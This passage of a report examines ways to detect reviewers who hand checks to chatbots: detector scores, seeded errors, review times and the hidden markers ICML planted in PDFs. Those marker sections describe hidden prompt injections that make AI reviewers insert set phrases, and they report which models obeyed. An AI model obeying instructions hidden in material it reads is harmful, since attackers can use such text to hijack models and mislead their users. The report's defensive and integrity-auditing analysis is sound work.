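For authors who had denied using AI, the chairs only had to show that an AI had contributed substantially, which is what Pangram detects best. The middle group is more doubtful. If an author's style or way of polishing misleads the detector, it will probably do so in all of that author's papers, so a second flagged paper adds less evidence than it seems to. Most of the 178 papers probably broke the rule, since polishing alone would rarely produce such high scores unless errors cluster heavily. But we can't tell from the published tests how many didn't, and the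 chairs ruled out appeals for all 178 under standard circumstances.

An organisation can apply the same reasoning to a reviewer who writes many short reviews by looking at the share the detector flags. In the invented unit, an honest reviewer who polishes 50 reviews a day would get one or two flags at Pangram's 3.1% rate, or about ten if the polishing were careless. A delegator would get about 49 if the detector worked well on the chatbot's text. This comparison is much more useful than a single flag, but it has the same weakness as the NeurIPS decisions.

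Screening is also less reliable on short reviews. When the NeurIPS chairs tested ten papers written by ChatGPT, Pangram flagged every window of the usual length, but only 91% of the 100-word windows and 62% of the 50-word ones. Many reviewers of automated decisions write only a sentence or two.

### Checks that leave no text

Text detectors are limited mainly because many human checks produce only a click or a score, leaving no text to test. If a rater also writes a critique, a detector can test that text but not the score, and the rater may have written the critique themselves to justify a score that came from a chatbot.

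Requiring written reasons for every decision would give the detector text to screen. But it would leave reviewers less time for the check itself, and it would encourage delegation if the earlier prediction about unread reasons is right.

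## Plant hidden markers in the material under review

Text detectors rely on a review's wording, so they can repeatedly flag an honest reviewer whose writing is a little like an AI's. A planted marker avoids this problem by hiding an instruction in the material under review that makes an AI include a recognisable phrase in its output. Reviewers who read the material themselves never see the instruction, but those who give the file to a chatbot and paste back its answer may submit the phrase too. ICML used markers in 2026 to enforce its ban on AI, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

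### How the method works

*Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method. For each paper, the organisers pick a phrase at random from a long list they have made. They hide an instruction in the paper's PDF, for instance in white text on a white page, telling any AI that reviews the paper to include that phrase. When the review arrives, they search it for the phrase.

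A good phrase is one that people rarely write by chance but don't notice when it appears in a finished review. Rao and colleagues tried three kinds: a set of opening words such as "This paper explores the key aspect", a rare technical term, and an invented citation made of a common American surname and a recent year. They hid the instructions in papers submitted to ICLR and asked GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review them. With white text, the results were:

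| Marker | Number of possible markers | Share of AI reviews containing it, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% |
| Opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% |

The citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. It also survived in at least 94% of them when another AI paraphrased the text. Other ways of hiding the instruction were less reliable. One that worked on every paper with o1-mini almost never worked with Gemini. All four models are now old, so these rates show the method can work, but not how well it works today.

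### Why random choice prevents false accusations

Suppose the list has $N$ phrases and an honest review contains $m$ of them. The organisers drew the paper's phrase uniformly at random, independently of the review, so the chance of a false match is $m/N$. This holds whatever the reviewer's style or first language, and the organisers can count $m$ in the finished reviews rather than make assumptions about how people write. They also draw again for each paper, so false matches don't concentrate on one unlucky reviewer.

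False matches are much rarer when the list of possible markers is longer. Human reviews from ICLR 2021 contained, on average, about 4.6 of the 1,000 technical terms, so each review had a 0.46% chance of a false match. At that rate, a batch of 53,000 honest reviews would produce about 240 false accusations. The ICLR reviews contained an average of only 0.03 of the 109,989 citations, so the chance of a false match was about one in three million per review.

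An organisation that screens thousands of reviews needs to know the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly flagging at least one honest review in the batch. If a test wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest reviews, that probability is almost 100% for a batch of 10,000.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk equally among the reviews. To keep the family-wise error rate below 5% for the 10,022 ICLR reviews, the chance of a false match in each review could be at most one in 200,000. Even the list of citations has too few entries to make a false match that rare, so the corrected test could never flag anyone.

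Rao and colleagues instead count every appearance of every listed phrase across the batch and divide the total by $N$ to get an upper limit on the family-wise error rate. The ICLR 2021 reviews contained about 320 appearances of listed citations, which gives a limit of 320/109,989, or about 0.3%. If the limit is too high, the organisers exclude the phrases that appear in the most reviews and the reviews that contain the most phrases until it is low enough. They do this without looking at which phrase they drew for which paper, so they can't bias the result against anyone.

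To test the procedure, Rao and colleagues added 100 marked AI reviews to each of two sets of unmarked reviews, the 10,022 from 2021 and another 28,028 from ICLR 2024. With the family-wise error rate held to 1%, the citation test caught all 100 and flagged none of the others. At 0.1%, it still caught 92. The absence of false flags is reassuring, though the mathematics had made them very unlikely. The technical terms caught at most four of the 100, because so many honest reviews contained some of them. The 100 AI reviews already contained their markers, so this test didn't measure how often an AI obeys the instruction.

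### What ICML did

ICML's Policy A banned reviewers from using AI, and everyone assigned to it had either chosen it or said they would accept it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling an AI to include both in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, this worked more than 80% of the time on most leading models.

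Reviewing ran from 12 February to 12 March 2026. On the review form, each reviewer had to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy and understood that breaking it could lead to the rejection of their own papers (form reproduced in ICML, 2026). The organisers screened the reviews for the phrases, and a person then checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only commenting on it.

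The organisers found and deleted 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke the ban. For 51 of the reviewers, the test had flagged more than half of their reviews, so the organisers deleted the rest of their reviews too and removed them from the conference's pool. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by "reciprocal reviewers", authors who have to review other papers in return for submitting their own.

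The first version of the announcement attributed the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. On 26 March the organisers corrected this to 398, since the other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. The penalties therefore differed for the same offence. The 108 lost only their reviews, while the 398 also lost papers, as did their co-authors, who may have known nothing about the offence. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every paper by a reviewer who breaks the AI policy, whatever the paper's merit, and to give the names of people who violate its ethics standards to other conferences and journals that ask for them.

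Such heavy penalties require a very low risk of false matches, which is why the second phrase matters. If an honest review contains $m$ phrases from the dictionary, the chance that it contains both of the phrases drawn for that paper is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{170{,}000\times 169{,}999}.$$

The table applies this to the roughly 53,000 reviews written under Policy A.

| Dictionary phrases in each honest review | Chance of a false match in one review | Chance of at least one in 53,000 reviews |
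|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 27,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 516 million | 1 in 9,700 |
| 50 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 220 |

Agarwal and colleagues put the family-wise error rate at 1 in 10,000. The formula gives that rate if each review contained about eight dictionary phrases. If each paper had carried only one hidden phrase, the same assumption would give two or three false accusations on average.

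Coincidence therefore can't explain the 795 matches. The calculation doesn't cover other mistakes, such as an error in the organisers' records of which phrases went into which paper. A match shows that an AI read the paper and contributed text to the review, which is enough to prove a violation under a total ban, but it doesn't show that the AI judged the paper.

A hidden marker would prove less where some AI use is allowed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same test flagged about 2.9% of some 34,000 reviews under Policy B, compared with 1.5% under Policy A. ICML punished nobody for the flagged Policy B reviews. Policy B let reviewers ask an AI about the paper and have it polish their writing, and someone who did both in one conversation might have ended up with the marker phrases in a review that was otherwise their own. Others had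 probably let the AI write the review, which Policy B forbade, and the marker can't distinguish between the two groups.

### How many violations the markers missed

The 795 reviews are a minimum. If the marker failed one time in five and nobody edited the AI's text, the true number would be 795 / 0.8, or about 990, which is 1.9% of the reviews under the ban. But some reviewers surely edited it, and others would have used AI in ways the marker wasn't designed to catch.

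After reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under Policy A said they had used a language model anyway. The 506 reviewers ICML caught were about 5% of those under that policy, assuming they each wrote as many reviews as everyone else. The survey is only a rough guide, because about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered it, it excluded those already caught, and it counted any use of a language model, including polishing. Even so, the gap suggests that the markers missed most of the people who broke the ban.

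ICML randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to follow either policy to one of the two, and Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on samples of these reviewers' reviews. It labelled 48.2% of the reviews "Human" under the ban and 35.4% under Policy B. The other 52% under the ban can't all count as violations, because Pangram sometimes labels unaided writing "Mixed". But that error should affect both groups about equally, so the 13-point gap is good evidence that the ban reduced AI use, even though many reviewers ignored it.

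The flagged reviewers averaged 1.6 flagged reviews each, and only one in ten had more than half of their reviews flagged. If a reviewer pasted in a chatbot's text for all five of their papers, and each marker had an independent 80% chance of working, the test would flag more than half of their reviews 94% of the time. So most of the 506 probably used AI on only some of their papers, or edited its text on the others. This would fit the earlier prediction that people delegate most when a deadline is close, although ICML's figures don't show when anyone used AI.

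### Whom the method catches

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can evade the marker fairly easily, and that the method was public for almost all of the review period. The marker therefore catches mostly careless reviewers, and the absence of the phrase from a review is not evidence that a person wrote it.

Hidden markers catch only careless reviewers, but these tend to be the people who contributed least to their reviews. Someone who submits a review without noticing two odd phrases in it has probably not read the review closely, let alone the paper. Text detectors are more likely than markers to flag someone who wrote an honest review and had an AI tidy it.

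It's less clear how much damage these reviewers did. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that the flagged reviews were bad. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers by people randomly assigned to the two policies, and found that average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale. Many people in both groups used AI and many didn't, so this doesn't show that a chatbot reviews as well as a person. The case for rejecting 497 papers therefore rests more on reviewers having broken their promises, and on authors having asked for reviews without AI, than on any measured harm to the conference's decisions.

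### The objection to deceiving reviewers

NeurIPS used hidden prompts in 2026 to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots, which angered some reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who wrote that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks reviewers get too much of the blame for peer review's problems.

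Auer's experience also shows how a marker can hurt an innocent author. After finding hidden text in a paper, he assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers, and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind only when he found similar text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. His mistake was reasonable, because ICML, for example, treats hidden instructions from authors as grounds for rejecting all their submissions. Two days after its reviewing began, ICML told reviewers that it wouldn't penalise papers whose hidden prompts merely tried to detect AI use. NeurIPS replied individually to reviewers who reported the prompts, which didn't help authors whose reviewers never asked.

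Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. He is not a neutral judge of that support, but authors have a strong interest in a person reading their work, and the reviewers had explicitly promised to read it themselves.

An organisation can avoid most of the deception by saying in advance that files may contain markers and that reviewers should ignore any they find. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) propose something similar for teachers who hide markers in homework: the teachers would announce that they check for AI use, and treat a match as a reason to talk to the student. The researchers believe the announcement would deter more cheating than the markers would catch, but they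 didn't test this on students. An announcement would also warn people who want to avoid the marker. This drawback seems tolerable, since ICML still caught hundreds of people with its markers after the method had become public.

NeurIPS may also have given up the protection of choosing phrases at random. The phrases in The Transmitter's article include "The claims of the paper", which many people might write unprompted. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. If the phrases were the same everywhere, a reviewer who often uses them would match on paper after paper, and the organisers would have to estimate how common they are in human writing. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective. ICML showed that an organisation can at least publish the size of its dictionary and its error rate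 once the reviews are in.

### What happens when models stop obeying

The method depends on AI models following instructions that their user never wrote. In tests finished by 31 July 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues hid instructions in assignments as invisible characters and ran twelve trials per model. Several models, including older versions of Claude and Google's Gemini, followed the instructions every time. GPT-4 models did too, but the GPT-5 series never did, probably because the hidden characters didn't reach the model. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, described them, and said it hadn't followed them.

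These results don't give a current success rate for ICML's method, which hid instructions in PDFs. But AI companies have a strong reason to stop their models from following hidden instructions wherever they appear, because attackers can put them in a web page or email to take control of a model that reads it. If the companies succeed, their models will be safer, but the markers will no longer work.

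Aiersilan and colleagues recommend testing markers again just before each use. This is especially important in a small organisation, where many people may use the same chatbot. If the six delegators in the invented unit paste in text from a model that follows hidden instructions 80% of the time, the markers will expose about 240 of their 300 reviews each day. If an update then makes the model ignore those instructions, the markers will expose none. A manager who hasn't repeated the test may conclude that the delegation has stopped.

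### Would it work on case files, code or medical records?

The method also works on grant proposals. When Rao and colleagues hid markers in 52 of them, GPT-4o included the markers in 77–89% of its reviews, depending on the kind of marker. For an organisation like the invented unit, the main advantage is the low risk of false accusations. With ICML's dictionary and eight dictionary phrases per review, the unit's 1,700 honest reviews a day would produce a false match about once in 300,000 days. A text detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 17 of those reviews a day. Short reviews would contain fewer dictionary phrases, which lowers the risk further, but a strange phrase is easier to notice in a two-sentence review.

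Hidden markers can cause a problem in case files that they mostly don't in conference papers, because other people and programs rely on the files. In the invented unit, the AI system being checked reads the same file as the reviewer. If the marker is in the shared copy, the system might follow it and include the phrase in its own reasons, and an honest reviewer could then quote the phrase from there. The unit would have to mark only the reviewer's copy, keep a clean original, and record what it had added in case someone appeals.

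Hidden text in legal documents also looks like manipulation. Techdirt's *prompt injection*, a collection of news stories, includes one from August 2026 about a plaintiff without a lawyer who was caught hiding instructions to AI in court filings. The story quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge who had warned a year earlier that invisible instructions could bias an AI's summary of a case. A court or agency that hid its own instructions in case files would find it harder to condemn others for doing the same.

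This problem is worse for code, because programmers often have permission to use AI tools, and a tool that reads a marked file might write the phrase into the program. A company could instead mark a separate review copy, but a match would prove a violation only if the company had banned reviewers from giving the code to an AI for any purpose.

Medical records are the least suitable material for hidden markers. If a hospital uses an authorised AI tool to summarise records, the tool could copy a marker, such as an invented citation or an irrelevant technical term, into a summary that a doctor relies on. That risk seems too high for real patients' records, although a hospital could put markers in made-up cases.

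Hidden markers look better suited to checking the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI controls the text these contractors see, the contractors write critiques, and nobody's treatment or benefits depend on the material they review. OpenAI would still have to keep the marker phrases out of its training data.

These markers don't help when the reviewer only clicks one of two verdicts. The hidden instruction would have to tell the AI which verdict to give, and an honest reviewer would match a randomly chosen verdict about half the time. An AI that obeyed would also give a verdict unrelated to the case.

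## Test reviewers with known errors and examine records of their work

Even when a reviewer's only output is a click or a score, an organisation can put a known mistake into the reviewer's caseload and see whether they catch it. This seeded error shows whether the check works, but not whether a person or a chatbot did it. It reveals delegation only if the chatbot misses mistakes that a person who reads the case would catch.

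### Seeded errors in airports and data labelling

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who spots the item presses a button, learns at once that it was fictional, and checks the bag again without it. An organisation that seeds errors into decisions about people similarly needs to reveal and remove them afterwards, so that nobody acts on a false case.

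*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more fictional items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fictional items. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fictional ones. A score on seeded errors can therefore overstate how well a check works.

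One reason may be that some fictional items look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that about a third of such images were rated unrealistic in some way. The share was 8% when the item was inside baggage and 65% when it lay on loose objects in a tray. Seeded cases in an office could have the same problem if, for example, they all contain a kind of mistake that the real system never makes.

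Companies that pay people to label data also mix in items with known answers to score the labellers and give them feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous blood cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. Labellers missed fewer of them when cancerous cells made up half of the known-answer images than when they made up 20%. Seeded errors can therefore change how people work as well as measure it, because they affect how often people expect to find something wrong.

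### Honest reviewers miss many rare errors

People often overlook things that seldom appear. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. Epping and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, which made up 10% of the images. The students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew how common the cells were. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because most of the students tended to judge cells as non-cancerous.

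Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become much readier to answer that nothing is there, but not noticeably worse at telling targets from other things. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. Professionals didn't differ significantly from novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

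Looking for a shape in an image isn't the same as judging a decision, but people also miss many errors when they check an AI's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings in 21% of instances with a planted error and 17% of instances where the AI was right. A test that counts only changed verdicts could therefore miss many errors that reviewers had noticed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Many who missed a defect were highly confident, and some had seen evidence of it but misread it. So a reviewer who misses a planted error and says the case looked fine may have read it honestly.

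Seeding can also help people find real errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for letters that rarely appeared. The students found 68.0% of them in ordinary sessions and 75.6% when extra, seeded letters were added. In a related experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that was never seeded. An organisation that seeds only wrong dates may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting wrong dates but not other errors. The seeds made up a quarter of all trials, far more than at an airport, so using fewer might help less.

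Caruso and colleagues found that people were more biased towards "nothing there" when they learned after every trial whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Giving feedback only on seeded cases should avoid that. An organisation that mainly wants to catch more errors could also have a second person check each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images was no better at raising detection than having two people screen each image.

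### What ten seeds can show

Suppose that each reviewer in the invented unit gets one seeded case a day for ten working days. People who read their cases catch 80% of the seeds, and the chatbot catches 20%. If all the seeds are equally hard and each result is independent, a reviewer who catches each seed with probability $p$ will catch four or fewer with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

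The chance of catching four or fewer errors is about 97% for a delegator and 0.6% for someone who reads the cases. If the unit flagged everyone who scored in that range, it would expect to flag nearly all of the six delegators, with about a one-in-five chance of also flagging at least one of the 34 honest reviewers. Repeating the test every two weeks for a year would produce five or six false flags on average.

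These good results depend on the assumed catch rates. The table shows what the same rule would do with others.

| Readers catch | Chatbot catches | Readers flagged | Delegators flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.6% | 97% |
| 80% | 40% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 44% | 20% | 53% | 97% |
| 44% | 71% | 53% | 4% |

If readers and the chatbot both catch 80% of seeded errors, the test can't identify who delegates, although it shows that most of the errors get caught. The last row combines the experts' 44% from *EduPanel* with the best result for AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). The two rates come from different tasks, so they don't describe any real workplace. But in a unit where both rates held, the test would flag about 18 honest reviewers and probably none of the delegators.

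Ten seeds are enough in the first row only because 80% and 20% are so far apart. They are too few to tell which of two ordinary reviewers is better. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Their screeners needed an average of 125 seeds each to reach a reliability of 0.7, and 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum usually recommended when a score has consequences for the person. By the same formula, ten seeds would give a reliability of only about 0.16. The airport's screeners saw an average of 345 seeds every six months, but the invented unit would need about 43 weeks to reach 214 at one seed a day.

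A low score could also come from a reviewer who approves everything unread. To distinguish this reviewer from a delegator, the test can include errors that chatbots catch easily but people often overlook, such as a wrong total in a long table. A delegator should catch most of these, while a reviewer who reads nothing would miss them.

The unit also needs cases without planted errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the researchers made four copies of each paper, left one clean, and put four errors, each of a different type, into each of the other three. They varied whether the errors were subtle, clear or blatant.

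### Finding errors that chatbots miss

A seeded error that exposes delegation has to be easy for a person to catch and hard for a chatbot. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of them. An earlier set of errors was not useful because the models caught them too easily. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

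This suggests that the invented unit could remove an essential document, such as proof of income, from a file and leave the system's approval in place. However, Litvak didn't give the papers to human reviewers, so the results don't show that people notice omissions more often than chatbots do.

Running the same model three times didn't reveal additional errors, which suggests that a model that misses a seed once will usually miss it again. But different models missed different errors, and all the systems together caught 93, so the unit would have to try each seed on several popular chatbots. It would also have to repeat its trials as new models come out, because Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026 and newer models may catch more.

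It may be easier to seed errors that the chatbot lacks the information to catch. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure from a company's financial statement. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the statement, and all of them with nine lookups. A seeded error that a reviewer can find only by opening a record in another system should get past a chatbot that has only pasted text, but not an AI agent that can open the record itself.

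The unit could also reuse the system's real past mistakes as seeds, since a chatbot is likely to make some of the same ones. At the error rates assumed earlier, the chatbot would catch about 40% of the system's errors. With ten of these seeds, the test would flag only 63% of delegators, as the table shows. With twenty, flagging everyone who caught 11 or fewer would find 94% of delegators and wrongly flag 1% of readers, if readers still caught 80% of the seeds.

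The unit could learn what readers catch by giving the seeded errors to a few people working in a supervised room without AI. Supervision may make them do better than they would at their own desks. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which people found more targets overall when researchers filmed them. The unit should therefore expect honest reviewers to score somewhat lower in ordinary work and set its threshold accordingly.

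### Time per case

Seeded errors take work to prepare, whereas many computer systems already record how long a reviewer spends on each case. The best-known example of such evidence concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor said. Cigna's system, called PxDx, let doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file.

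At that average, at most 2% of the claims could have received a full minute of attention. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month, which allows about ten seconds per claim even if the doctor spent 168 working hours on nothing else. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), ProPublica, which published the report, and Clarkson, a law firm suing Cigna, concluded that a person must have been confirming the algorithm's decisions in bulk. Cigna disputes this, and a spokesperson said in Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* that PxDx was a simple tool to speed up payments to doctors and that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" it.

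The courts haven't settled the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claims for denied benefits but let them amend them. The judge allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue, according to Courthouse News. By 24 August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

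If the allegations are right, Cigna built rubber-stamping into its doctors' jobs through its own tool, PxDx, and the doctors weren't hiding a second AI from the company. Review times are good for detecting this kind of rubber-stamping, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. They are much less useful for detecting a reviewer who leaves the case open while a chatbot does the work.

Less extreme review times also have many innocent explanations. The case may be simple, the reviewer may have seen dozens like it or read it on paper, or the employer may have demanded speed. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, said her managers told her to work faster even though she was catching mistakes such as the wrong patient's name or the wrong body part.

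Experienced people also take shortcuts that don't involve a second AI. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise AI coding agents. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A developer who does this may approve a long change quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, but found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline answers or ones that were easy to grade. Reviewers who do this will spend very little time on some cases and much more on others.

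Comparing a reviewer's time on each case with the case's length might be more useful. Reading 40 pages takes much longer than reading four, but pasting either into a chatbot takes about the same time. This is an untested guess, and a reviewer who always turns straight to the one page that matters would also spend about the same time on long and short cases.

### Typing, pasting and opened files

Software can also record what reviewers type and paste, as researchers have done with crowd workers. If a reviewer copies a whole case and a minute later pastes in a finished paragraph of reasons, delegation is a plausible explanation. But reviewers also copy cases into their own notes or a translation program, and paste reasons from a template or a word processor. Reviewers who dictate may hardly type at all.

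A cautious delegator can read the chatbot's answer on a phone and retype it. This typing may have fewer pauses and corrections than normal writing, but so could that of an honest reviewer who copied out a handwritten draft or worked out the wording beforehand.

Records of opened files are most useful when they show that a reviewer didn't open something essential. If a decision depends on a medical report and the reviewer approved the decision without opening it, the unit has good reason to ask why. The reviewer may have read a printed copy, used a preview that the system doesn't log, or known the report from an earlier case. An opened file is much weaker evidence that a person read it, because a delegator also has to open the file to give it to the chatbot. The log can therefore record the right action when no one did the check, as with the spare barcodes in hospitals.

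### Similar mistakes and follow-up questions

Two reviewers who use the same chatbot are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a unit gives two reviewers the same 100 cases with known yes-or-no answers, and each gets ten wrong. If their errors are independent, they will share about one error. If both submitted the same chatbot's answers, they could share all ten. Agreement on correct answers is much weaker evidence of a shared chatbot, because independent reviewers would also agree on most cases.

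Honest reviewers also share mistakes when they have had the same training, discuss cases with each other or face an unusually misleading file. Epping and colleagues warn that the tendency to miss rare errors can also cause people who work under similar conditions to make overlapping errors, as it did for the students whose majority vote made things worse. The unit should therefore compare a suspicious pair with other pairs who checked the same cases. With 40 reviewers there are 780 possible pairs, so a similarity that arises by chance in only one pair in 1,000 would still appear in the unit about half the time. Delegators may also escape this test by using different chatbots, since Litvak found that AI systems overlap only partly in the errors they catch.

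A manager can also ask a reviewer in person which document decided a recent case, what evidence went against the verdict and what would have changed it. A reviewer who never looked at the case may struggle to answer, but so may an honest one who is nervous, is speaking a second language or has forgotten the case. Forgetting would be easy in the invented unit, where each person checks 250 cases a week. It is fairer to ask on the same day and let the reviewer reopen the file. Asking randomly chosen colleagues the same kind of questions will show how much an honest reviewer usually remembers. However, a reviewer who delegated the case but read the chatbot's reasons carefully may still answer well.

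### Software that looks for AI tools

An employer can also search work computers for unapproved AI tools. Canale and Soulis built a Windows detector for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on the computer. Every hour, it checks which programs are connected to known AI services, which AI tools are installed and what has run on the machine. It doesn't read anyone's text or block anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice they must acknowledge.

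In November 2026, Canale and Soulis reported a test of a new detector on 12 agents built for the purpose, three other AI components and nine harmless programs. They repeated the test five times on one computer. Some of the harmless programs behaved exactly like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged all of these lookalikes. The detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs.

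An agent that was active only intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. If hourly scans were independent, the detector would have a 96% chance of detecting such an agent at least once in an eight-hour day. But it can miss an agent that runs briefly and then disappears, or one that reaches its AI service through an unknown intermediary. The test produced no false alarms, but it included so few harmless programs that the true false positive rate could still be above 20%.

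The detector wasn't designed to catch a reviewer opening a chatbot in a browser, which is the most obvious way to delegate a check. An employer may be able to see this in the web traffic on its own network, but neither method would reveal a chatbot on the reviewer's phone. Both can also flag reviewers who use AI for something harmless, such as planning a holiday during lunch, or whose ordinary software contacts an AI service in the background. The invented unit lets reviewers use AI to gather and understand a case if they disclose it, so finding a tool there wouldn't show that anyone had broken the rules. The unit would have to compare the tool with the reviewer's disclosures, and even an undisclosed tool might not have made the judgement.

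## Decide what a flag proves and how to respond

A detector's flag, a missed seed or an AI tool on a work computer makes it more likely that a reviewer delegated the judgement, but doesn't prove it. How much more likely depends on how often honest reviewers show the same sign.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose the invented unit runs a text detector on one randomly chosen review from each of its 40 reviewers. The six delegators paste in a chatbot's reasons, while the other 34 write their own and have an AI polish them. At the rates given earlier, the detector flags 98.3% of the chatbot's reviews and 3.1% of the polished ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the test by the ratio of those two rates:

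$$\frac{6}{34}\times\frac{98.3}{3.1}\approx 5.6$$

Odds of 5.6 to 1 mean that a flagged reviewer has about an 85% chance of being a delegator. The unit would flag about seven people, one of them innocent.

The 15% depends heavily on the assumptions. If only a third of the honest reviewers polish with AI, it falls to 6%. If the honest reviewers polish carelessly and the detector flags 20% of their reviews, it rises to 54%. If the delegators use a new chatbot whose text the detector catches only 22% of the time, it rises to 44%. The figure also depends on what counts as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, accepting "Mixed" labels and lower-confidence results together raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. The same increase in the invented unit would make a flagged reviewer more likely innocent than not.

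The calculation also assumes one review per person. If the unit screened all 50 of each person's daily reviews and investigated everyone with at least one flag, it would investigate the six delegators and about 27 of the 34 honest reviewers.

A detector's average error rate may be wrong for the person under suspicion. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering can't remove this problem, because an assessor generally doesn't know how a given student writes. Any useful detector that works from a single finished text will wrongly flag some people whose writing resembles an AI's. Garland therefore opposes using detector scores as the sole evidence of misconduct. An employer could reduce the problem by comparing a suspect review with the same person's old ones, but a new recruit wouldn't have any.

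### Adding a seeded-error test

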